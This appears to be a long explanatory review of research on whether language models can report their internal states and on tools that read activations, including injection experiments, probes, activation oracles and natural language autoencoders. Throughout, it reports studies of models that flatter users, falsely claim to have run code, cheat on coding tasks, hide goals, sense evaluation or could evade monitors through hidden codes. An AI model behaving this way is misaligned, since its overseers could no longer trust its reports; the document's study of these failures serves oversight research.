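Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by planting a state that appears nowhere in the text. To get a pattern for a word like "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers *v* that stands for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and changed its activations at one layer while it read the question and replied:

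new activation = old activation + α · v

Here α is the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it named the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from what it had already written. Across 50 words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the released models reported no thoughts in 100 trials, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections also didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

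A success rate of one in five is too low to rely on, though Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because nothing in training had prepared the models for them. Even a successful trial confirms very little of what the model said. Opus 4.1 correctly linked one injected pattern to loudness or shouting, but Lindsey warns that its remark that the thought was "overly intense" may be confabulation, a fluent report of something that isn't there. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

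Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent about its goals. The researcher writes the model's reply for it, for instance answering an unrelated sentence with "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say that. The model normally says it was an accident. But if the researcher goes back and injects the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model more often says it meant the word and invents a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the reply doesn't have this effect. The model's answer to "did you mean to?" therefore depends on something like its earlier intention and carries some real information, but a user would read it in the same reply as the invented reason, which carries none.

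Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and correctly named up to 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7% and correctly named up to 12.9%. Neither raised a false alarm, but with only 30 and 50 control trials, the true rates could be several per cent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

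Qwen also said yes to some of their control questions. Under injection at one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often, so a habit of saying yes doesn't explain the whole effect, but it probably explains some of the apparent detections.

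Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections as such. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. This is consistent with the models detecting only that something is unusual. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a model could in principle represent its own state without being able to identify where that state came from. Either way, the result is discouraging for explaining decisions, because the belief that led an agent to delete a file is usually an ordinary one, and a method that detects only unusual states will miss it.

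*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open model Gemma 3-27B detects an injected concept. Features in the layers after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance, and they suppress later features that would otherwise make the model say it detects nothing. Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. The version of Gemma without any assistant training couldn't do the task, and claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected. In another model, OLMo, false alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one.

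Training can also keep a model from reporting what it detects. When Macar and colleagues edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that learning to refuse also taught the model to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen-32B, where evidence of an injection appears in the middle layers and weakens before the model produces a word. A model's denial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the model can deny an injection while its middle layers still carry evidence of it.

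### The concepts a model is poised to say

If only some of a model's internal states can reach its answers, it helps to know which. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, offers a way to find them, called the Jacobian lens. Imagine nudging an activation slightly and watching how the final layer changes, both at that token and at every later one. For small nudges, a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes the effect. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand passages of text:

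J = average of (change in a final-layer activation ÷ change in the activation at this layer)

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the matrix W that the model itself uses to score the next token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the words with the highest shares form a ranked list. The averaging is the important step because an activation may push the model towards a word for reasons peculiar to one passage. Averaging over a thousand passages leaves the model's general tendency to produce the word if the occasion arises.

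This gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. An activation's "J-space component" is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. The researchers tested whether the model could report this component more easily than the rest of the activation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with an equally strong one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

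For a fairer test, the researchers recorded a concept's whole pattern, much as Lindsey had done, and split it into a J-space part, which made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same standard size before swapping them. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. Even that small effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

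Some of this result is built into the method, as the researchers acknowledge. They looked for directions that make the model say things, so changing those directions should change what it says. The same directions also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write out, which is more informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, gives an example in which Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the lens but in neither the question nor the answer, and when the researchers replace it with "ant", Claude answers 6. The study takes its name from a theory of human consciousness in which a small shared workspace broadcasts information to the rest of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research".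 The finding matters for self-report whether or not Claude is conscious.

The most troubling results for anyone who asks a model for its reasons concern what happens outside the J-space. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked to. Both tasks used the information that the text was Spanish, but the report relied on a copy that the writing didn't use. When the researchers deleted the contents of the J-space, Claude still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, while its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. So a hint might change a multiple-choice answer by a route that the model can't report, which could explain why no model mentioned some of the hints. If a lender's model rejects applicants from one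 district in the same automatic way, it may be sincere but wrong when it says that the district played no part.

Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. In one test, researchers asked Claude either to continue a passage about past events or to say when the events happened, and then showed it the passage. Claude continued the passage in the correct tense, but "past" appeared in the J-space only when the question was about time. So even if a model can say afterwards which tense it used, the tense may not have been available for report when it wrote the sentence.

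### Training models to report on themselves

Models get better at what developers reward, and ordinary training seldom rewards them for describing themselves accurately. In an early attempt to change this, Nicholas Roy, Junkyung Kim and Neil Rabinowitz (2022, *Explainability via Causal Self-Talk*) trained agents in a simulated 3D world to send messages to themselves and act on them. These messages served as explanations and also helped to cause the agent's actions, so someone could edit a message and see the behaviour change.

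Anthropic has since found a similar effect in a language model. Its researchers trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions, not on its conduct in the task itself. The model still behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed those concepts. This meets Li's causality condition in the direction from words to behaviour. An investigator who trains a model to explain a decision may therefore end up with a different model from the one that made it.

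Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much each consideration counts in their decisions. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the researchers trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for each feature, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge of what people care about. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, rather than observing a decision as they made it. For a standing preference, such as marking down applicants from one district, a stored fact would be just as useful to an investigator, as long as it stayed up to date.

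Confessions deal with the incentive to hide misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Manas Joglekar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a request and then write a separate account of any way the answer fell short. They rewarded the account only for honesty, and it didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a failing. They found that when the model lied or cut corners in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. But a confession covers only failings that the model can recognize, so it can't reveal why the model preferred option B if the model can't identify the reason.

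*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) aims to get a model to answer any question about its own behaviour accurately. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, alongside the assistant that talks to users. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can use the activations that produced the assistant's replies, but its training doesn't reward it for being helpful or agreeable. It trains on questions whose answers the researchers can check. In some, it reads a user's request and predicts a fact about the assistant's reply, which the researchers compare with five actual replies. In others, the assistant has been given a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the reply without seeing the instruction. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train the observer on questions about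 how the assistant would act if the request were slightly different.

The researchers then tested the methods on questions unlike those used in training, including whether the assistant had changed an ethical judgement to please the user, had falsely claimed to have run some code, or was cheating on a programming task. They measured each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

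| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a second model that answers questions about activations) | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Asking the assistant came last, but it did much better than chance. Its spoken answers may have been right less often than its score suggests, because the scores come from the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer. An assistant that denies everything can still score well if it denies its real misdeeds with less confidence, but a user who sees only the words can't see that difference.

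To test for privileged access, the researchers trained two larger models from other developers on the same questions about Qwen. These scored 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer. That gap probably overstates the benefit of sharing weights, because an outside model with no such training scored 0.828 by reading transcripts. The two trained outsiders may have been poor at the task. The observer led the best outsider by only about 0.08. When both were allowed to reason before giving a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and the outside model, GLM-5.3, which is much larger, scored 0.822.

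The study also covers just one assistant, with its chain of thought turned off, and the cheating test has only 40 cases. The researchers scored yes-or-no judgements but did not check the explanations the observer gave in its own words, which someone looking for a belief or a goal would read. They did not test the observer on models that others had secretly trained to pursue a hidden objective. They also acknowledge that the observer may have learned to predict the assistant from the outside, without putting any internal state into words.

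As a side effect, training the observer raised the score for the assistant's own answers to follow-up questions from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers can't tell whether the assistant learned to report on itself or began to behave in ways that are easier to detect. They advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, because it could learn to evade the observer.

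## How does a reader answer questions about activations?

A model's own account leaves out whatever the model can't or won't put into words. A reader works from the model's activations instead, so it may recover some of what is missing. But a reader is trained on examples, and those examples shape its answers. This effect is easier to see in simpler tools.

### Probes

A linear probe answers one yes-or-no question about one activation *h*:

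P(yes) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in a list *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training sets only *w* and *b*. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so training a probe for that model sets 4,097 numbers.

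To build a probe for "has this applicant missed a payment?", a researcher runs the lender's model on many applications, records an activation from the same layer each time, and labels each activation yes or no. Training then adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The researcher must already know the answers for the training applications, and each new question requires a new probe and new labels.

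The number of probes grows quickly. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests whether models keep track of objects in boxes, which takes 100 probes, one for each object. If a box holds a peach and a watch, two probes should output yes and the other 98 no. Probes that always output no would be right 98% of the time, so high accuracy may be weak evidence that the probes can detect what a box holds. The results also depend on which token's activation the researcher reads. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, did not store the contents of all the boxes in the final token's activation.

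### Joining a name to an attribute

Suppose a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Ordinary probes could find two names and two occupations in the activations without showing who has which job. In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt introduced propositional probes to recover the pairing. Probes first pick out the names and attributes among the tokens. The method then compares their activations along a few directions, called the binding subspace, where "Greg" resembles "nurse" more than it resembles "physicist". Matching each name with the attribute it most resembles gives propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

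The researchers trained these probes on simple template sentences, but the probes still worked when the sentences were turned into short stories or translated into Spanish. In some cases, the probes' outputs matched the text the model had read even though the model's answers did not, for instance when an instruction hidden in the text or a gender stereotype led the model to misstate the facts. The method covers only a fixed list of names and attributes, which someone has to choose beforehand.

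An older probe could score any proposition that someone wrote out as a sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), a passage describes several beakers and then changes to their contents. To find what the network represents the second beaker as holding at the end, the probe averages the activations of the eight tokens that first described that beaker. It then compares the average with encoded versions of sentences such as "the second beaker has 2 green" and picks the best match. This works because the networks in the study, BART and T5, process a whole passage at once, so the activations of early tokens can reflect later events. Most current chat models process text from left to right, so a token's activations can't reflect anything that comes after it.

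### Asking an untrained copy

The easiest reader to build is a second copy of the target model, which needs no extra training because it can already put things into words. Two methods from early 2024 work this way: Patchscopes, by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and SelfIE, by Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao. The researcher records an activation while the model processes one text, then runs the model on a different prompt that contains a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with the recorded one and lets the model continue. A Patchscopes prompt might show several words, each followed by a copy of itself, and end with the placeholder, so that the model's next word names what the activation represents. A SelfIE prompt is a request to summarize a message, with placeholders where the message should be.

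Neither method needs labels, and both allow answers in free text. But the copy wasn't trained to handle an activation from the middle of a network in place of a word, so the results are unpredictable. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* warns that the explanations can sound sensible even when they are entirely made up.

A very small amount of training helps. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, leave the model unchanged and train only an adapter that adjusts the activation before it goes in:

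adjusted activation = α · v + c

Here α is a single number and *c* is a list of numbers as long as the activation *v*, so for Llama-3.1-8B the adapter would have 4,097 numbers, as many as one linear probe. The adapter is trained on activation patterns that already have descriptions, which other interpretability tools produce in bulk. Such a small change makes a difference, which suggests that the copy could already interpret much of what it received, as long as the input was in a suitable form.

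### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained the copy itself to answer questions about activations, much as developers train models to answer questions about images. They used another language model to write instructions, such as "talk like a pirate", along with questions and answers about each one. The target model reads an instruction and then a user's message, and software records its activations. The reader gets the activations and a question, and is trained to give the prepared answer.

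In some training examples, the reader receives activations only from the user's message. The target model processed the pirate instruction before that message, so these activations can still carry traces of the instruction, and the reader has to find those traces to answer correctly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this training fixes the mismatch that causes problems for Patchscopes, because the reader has practiced with activations as input. The review also raises the question of how far the skill extends beyond the kinds of question in the training data.

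### The activation oracle

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a reader that could answer any question about any activation. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a low-rank adapter, a compact set of corrections to them. Switching the adapter off turns the oracle back into the target model, so the same software can serve as both.

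The target model first reads a text called the target prompt. For training, the researchers collected the model's activations a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its layers, taking a third of the examples from each depth. An example could contain the activation of a single token or those of a run of up to 50. For testing, they used the halfway point. The oracle also worked with activations from depths of 33% and 66%, which were not in its training data, but did much worse with those from the first tenth of the network, where the target model has computed little about the text.

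Next comes the oracle prompt. This gives the number of the layer, then one placeholder (a question mark) for each activation, then the question. For three activations from layer 18 of a model reading a film review, it would look like this:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The oracle runs its first two layers on this prompt as it would on any other text. At each placeholder, it then adds the target model's activation *v* to its own activation *h*:

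h' = h + |h| · v / |v|

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing *v* by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as *h*, the activation already there. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 200). The length of *h* is 5, so the oracle adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). It would get the same result from v = (0, 20). The oracle can therefore take activations from any layer without anyone first adjusting their length, but it receives no information about what that length was.

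Karvonen and colleagues first tried LatentQA's method, which overwrites the reader's own activation with the target model's. During training, the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew to about 100,000 times their original length at the point of injection. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this growth as the reason for adding the target's activation instead. A likely explanation is that overwriting replaces the oracle's activation *h* with a vector of length |h|, so training keeps lengthening *h* to make the inserted signal stronger. When the oracle adds the two vectors, they always have equal lengths, so lengthening *h* doesn't strengthen the signal relative to *h*.

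After the injection, the remaining layers run as usual and the oracle generates its answer one token at a time. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training data | Examples | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the system prompt | 64,000 | A language model that could read the system prompt |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Seven existing labelled datasets |
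| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The text itself |

The system prompt is the block of instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. These questions come from the LatentQA data, and a typical one asks about the assistant's tone. The classification questions ask, for example, whether a review is negative, whether a text mentions London, or whether "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true. Two thirds of the classification examples supply only one activation, because an oracle that receives the activations of a whole sentence can often reconstruct the sentence and answer from that. For the third kind of data, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. Nobody has to label this data, so researchers can make as much of it as they have text for.

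### From a target prompt to an answer

The researchers tested the oracle on a hidden goal using models trained to play the word game Taboo. Such a model tries to get the user to guess a secret word, say "tree", without saying it. One test prompt reads "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model gives a harmless reply that doesn't reveal the word.

An investigator who wants to know what the model is up to records one activation, at the marker that opens the model's turn. The model has read the demand by then but hasn't written anything. If the target is a version of Qwen3-8B, the investigator can take the activation from layer 18, halfway through, and give the oracle a prompt such as:

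Layer 18: ? What is the model trying to do?

The oracle receives only one placeholder, one activation and the question, not the demand, the reply or the model's training data. In the example that Karvonen and colleagues illustrate, its answers revealed both the goal of the game and the word "tree". With a prompt like the one above, the word is the more impressive find, because anyone who knew that a user had demanded "the word" might guess that a game was going on. The oracle had also trained only on activations from the original model, before that model learned Taboo. This example is a success, but when the oracle read the activations of the whole prompt, it named the secret word in only 21% of cases.

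Questions about beliefs work in the same way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test on a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden trait. They asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. In one version of the test, they forced the oracle to answer with one of those two words and compared the scores it gave them. An oracle may favour whichever option it read last, so they asked again with the options reversed and took the average:

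½ · [(evaluation score − deployment score), first order + (evaluation score − deployment score), reversed order]

An oracle used this way does the job of a probe without requiring anyone to collect labels for the new question. Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop the method, hopes that oracles can serve as probes "on demand".

The model an oracle is trained from can limit what the oracle finds. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes tests by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. They trained an oracle from each model. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss the one it shared with its base model. An investigator therefore needs to train the oracle from a copy of the model saved before the suspicious training, and an outsider may not have one.

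### What more data changed

Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained copy with oracles trained on system-prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on all three kinds of data. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. On a test of invented facts that the researchers had trained into the target models, such as a fictional person's favourite food, the open models' oracles scored about 5% without training and about 14% with the full mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of mixture made no clear difference for that model.

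The full mixture was also larger, so variety might not have been the cause. To check, the researchers trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each, one using only the first two kinds of example and the other using all three. The second did better on most tests, even though 60% of its examples were text prediction and so it saw far fewer questions with answers. Increasing the mixed examples from 400,000 to the full million improved results further. Variety and quantity therefore both matter, at least for that model.

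The researchers also tried training on the concepts found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into a small number of components from a long list. The results were mixed, and they left this data out. The 2026 observer study from the previous section also found mixed results when its researchers trained an activation oracle on their own questions about the assistant's behaviour instead of its usual data. The new oracle was better at detecting cheating on programming tasks, where its AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.950, but worse on the other four tests, and the average fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

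### Readers that answer through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make the reader answer from a short list that people can inspect. Their system has two parts. The encoder turns each activation *a* into a few concepts:

a' = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

The encoder uses a table of numbers, W_enc, to score 32,768 possible concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts the result into a list of numbers that the decoder can take as input. The decoder, an adapted copy of the target model, uses this list to answer a question and never receives the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

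The encoder and decoder first train together on web text, cut into pieces of 48 tokens. The target model reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder receives the activations for the last 16 of these, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 tokens. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used until the researchers added a training term that pulls unused concepts towards activations they almost match. Separate software then writes a description of each concept from the passages that activate it most.

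In a second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. The labels come from the target model's behaviour. The researchers asked the model several questions after each conversation, and kept the conversation only if all the answers fitted the same assumption. These labels are closer to labels for beliefs than anything in the 2025 oracle's training. The decoder was tested on two attributes it had not trained on, gender and age. It did about as well as a LatentQA reader that could see the whole activation, provided the first stage had covered at least 36 million tokens. On some harder tasks, the limit of 16 concepts per token reduced accuracy.

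The list provides a partial check on an answer. When a target model refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability. The researchers found concepts related to liability among the active ones, so the decoder didn't invent the topic with no basis in the activations, but this doesn't show that liability caused the refusal. Other lists are harder to use. In one case where the model took the user to be a man, the relevant concepts were descriptions of the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

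### Feeding in every layer

An investigator using the 2025 oracle has to choose which layer to read, and a poor choice loses information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, using Qwen3-8B and their AObench benchmarks. Reading layer 22 worked better than reading layer 18, and reading layers 21 to 25 together worked better still. The extra activations make the oracle's prompt longer, which slows training.

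In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, published in August 2026, Dami Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce remove the choice by giving the oracle activations from every layer of the target model. Each activation enters the oracle at the same layer it came from. An activation from layer 40 enters at layer 40, where the copy's own weights already handle activations of that kind. In the 2025 design, it would enter just after layer 2, and the adapter would have to learn to make sense of it there.

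The training data also changed. In the version for Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle answers questions about what the target model assumes about its user in 37.5% of the examples and predicts nearby web text in another 37.5%. It predicts the target model's reply in 20% and the next step of the model's chain of thought in the remaining 5%. So a quarter of the examples train the oracle to predict what the target model writes, which the web text examples can't do because other people wrote that text.

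### What the training rewards

For all these readers, training lowers the same quantity on each example:

loss = −log P(labelled answer | activations, question)

The loss depends only on whether the reader gives the labelled answer. In the 2025 oracle's training, a person could work out every label from the text around the activation, with some general knowledge for statements like the one about Paris. The oracle can therefore answer correctly by reading a conclusion that the target model had reached, but it can also recover the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that most of the training encourages text inversion because it consists of predicting nearby tokens.

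Training can also reward guessing. Bauer and colleagues argue that many LatentQA questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain. When the detail is missing, the loss is lowest if the oracle's probabilities match how common each answer is in the training data. For example, an oracle that can't determine which tone a system prompt specified does best by favouring the most common tone, and no label in the data trains it to answer "I don't know".

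Oracles face the same shortage of labels as probes for goals. The system-prompt data takes its answers from the assistant's instructions, so training scores an oracle equally well whether it reports the instruction or the goal. The Taboo result shows that an oracle can sometimes report a goal that isn't in the prompt, but the training loss didn't require this. Labels based on behaviour only partly solve the problem, because they can't cover a belief or goal that the target model doesn't reveal in its behaviour.

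A reader may also form a belief that the target model never had. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without putting them together. When asked about the user's nationality, the oracle puts them together and answers "Irish". The same could happen with Lucie's loan. The lender's model might represent her surname and district without drawing any conclusion about her ethnicity. If someone asked an oracle which ethnic group the model thinks she belongs to, the oracle could draw that conclusion itself and wrongly attribute it to the model.

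## Can a reader describe a model's state without being asked a question?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. With an activation oracle, the investigator has to think of what to ask, and a question such as whether the target model thinks a user is Russian suggests an answer. Training an NLA also requires no labelled answers, because each description is scored by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it. Researchers at Anthropic developed the method, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

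### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer, which is the reader, turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns that description back into an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a fixed prompt to instruct the verbalizer to describe a vector's meaning in four or five short pieces of text. As in an oracle's prompt, a placeholder marks where the activation goes. Here the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, the fixed list of numbers that a model looks up for a token before its first layer runs. In the open models, the software first scales the activation to a much larger magnitude than an ordinary embedding has, which the researchers suspect helps it pass through the verbalizer's early layers mostly unchanged.

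The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, which was about two thirds of the way through the model in most of the Claude experiments. Its only input is the description. It multiplies its own activation at the last token by a matrix and adds a constant vector to produce an estimate of the original activation.

Training tries to make the guess ĥ as close as possible to the original activation *h*:

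loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The software rescales activations to length 1, so only their directions matter. The squared error is 0 if the two directions are the same, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite.

### How each half learns

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Each description has a known correct output, the original activation, so the training software can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjust the weights to reduce it.

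This calculation can't reach the verbalizer, because the verbalizer passes text to the reconstructor. A small change to the verbalizer's weights makes a word slightly more or less likely, but the reconstructor receives either that word or a different one. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with −|h − ĥ|² as its reward. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that score better than the rest of the group more likely. Suppose the activation comes from a history of Korea's Joseon dynasty. If a description that mentions Korean court records leads to an error of 0.4 and one that mentions European kings leads to 0.7, the verbalizer becomes more likely to mention Korean court records.

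The verbalizer and the reconstructor both update on every batch of activations, but within each update, the verbalizer's reward treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the description to be in English, or even to make sense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start and a penalty to prevent this.

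For the warm start, they cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the target model's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about what the target model might be "thinking". The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

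The penalty applies during reinforcement learning. Leaving out a logarithm that the researchers also apply to the error, the reward becomes

reward = −|h − ĥ|² − β · KL(verbalizer now, verbalizer after the warm start)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from what they were after the warm start. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. A verbalizer that drifts into gibberish receives a large penalty, even if the reconstructor can decode the gibberish.

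An NLA therefore still answers a question, the same one for every activation, because its warm start trained it to say what matters for predicting the next piece of text. This probably makes it more likely to mention a passage's genre or last word than a goal the model is pursuing.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much of the warm start survives reinforcement learning. They trained NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and for one of them added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's summaries. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it from every description within 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and the fixed sentence used some of them without giving any information about the particular activation. In another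 run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, and by the end only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned the city. Training removes content that doesn't help reconstruct the activation, but false content can help reconstruct it.

### Fraction of variance explained

The usual score for an NLA compares its errors with those of a much lazier method, which always guesses the average activation h̄:

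FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

FVE (fraction of variance explained) is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for an NLA that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor guesses (0.96, 0.28) for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) for (0, 1), its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40. The average error is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.5 = 0.52.

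Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the score. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

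An NLA could have a high FVE on general text and still be unable to distinguish an applicant who missed a payment from one who didn't. Much of the variance across a large body of text comes from topic, style and the latest word, whereas a decision may depend on a much smaller difference. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true, or that the description covers 70% of what the model represents. In July 2026, researchers tested NLAs for three open models on a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar will buy, changing only the price. For all three models, always guessing the average activation for that problem was more accurate than using the NLA.

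### Looking for hidden codes

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, in which an odd synonym or the order of the paragraphs might carry information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. The FVE fell much further when they condensed each description to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but those edits also remove ordinary information.

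This is good evidence against codes in the wording, but weaker evidence against codes in the claims, because a good translation makes the same claims as the original. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes in the claims in a small artificial setting, where the texts came from templates and every fact in them was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false claims, so changing one made reconstruction worse. A separately trained reconstructor still used the true claims but depended far less on the false ones, so the false claims were a convention between the two networks that had trained together.

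Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a similar swap on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The task was to use a description to pick out the true account of a conversation. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own on Qwen's descriptions. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's in some tests, so the Gemma NLA may have a few private conventions that its own reconstructor has learned to use.

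### An English message and a Russian reply

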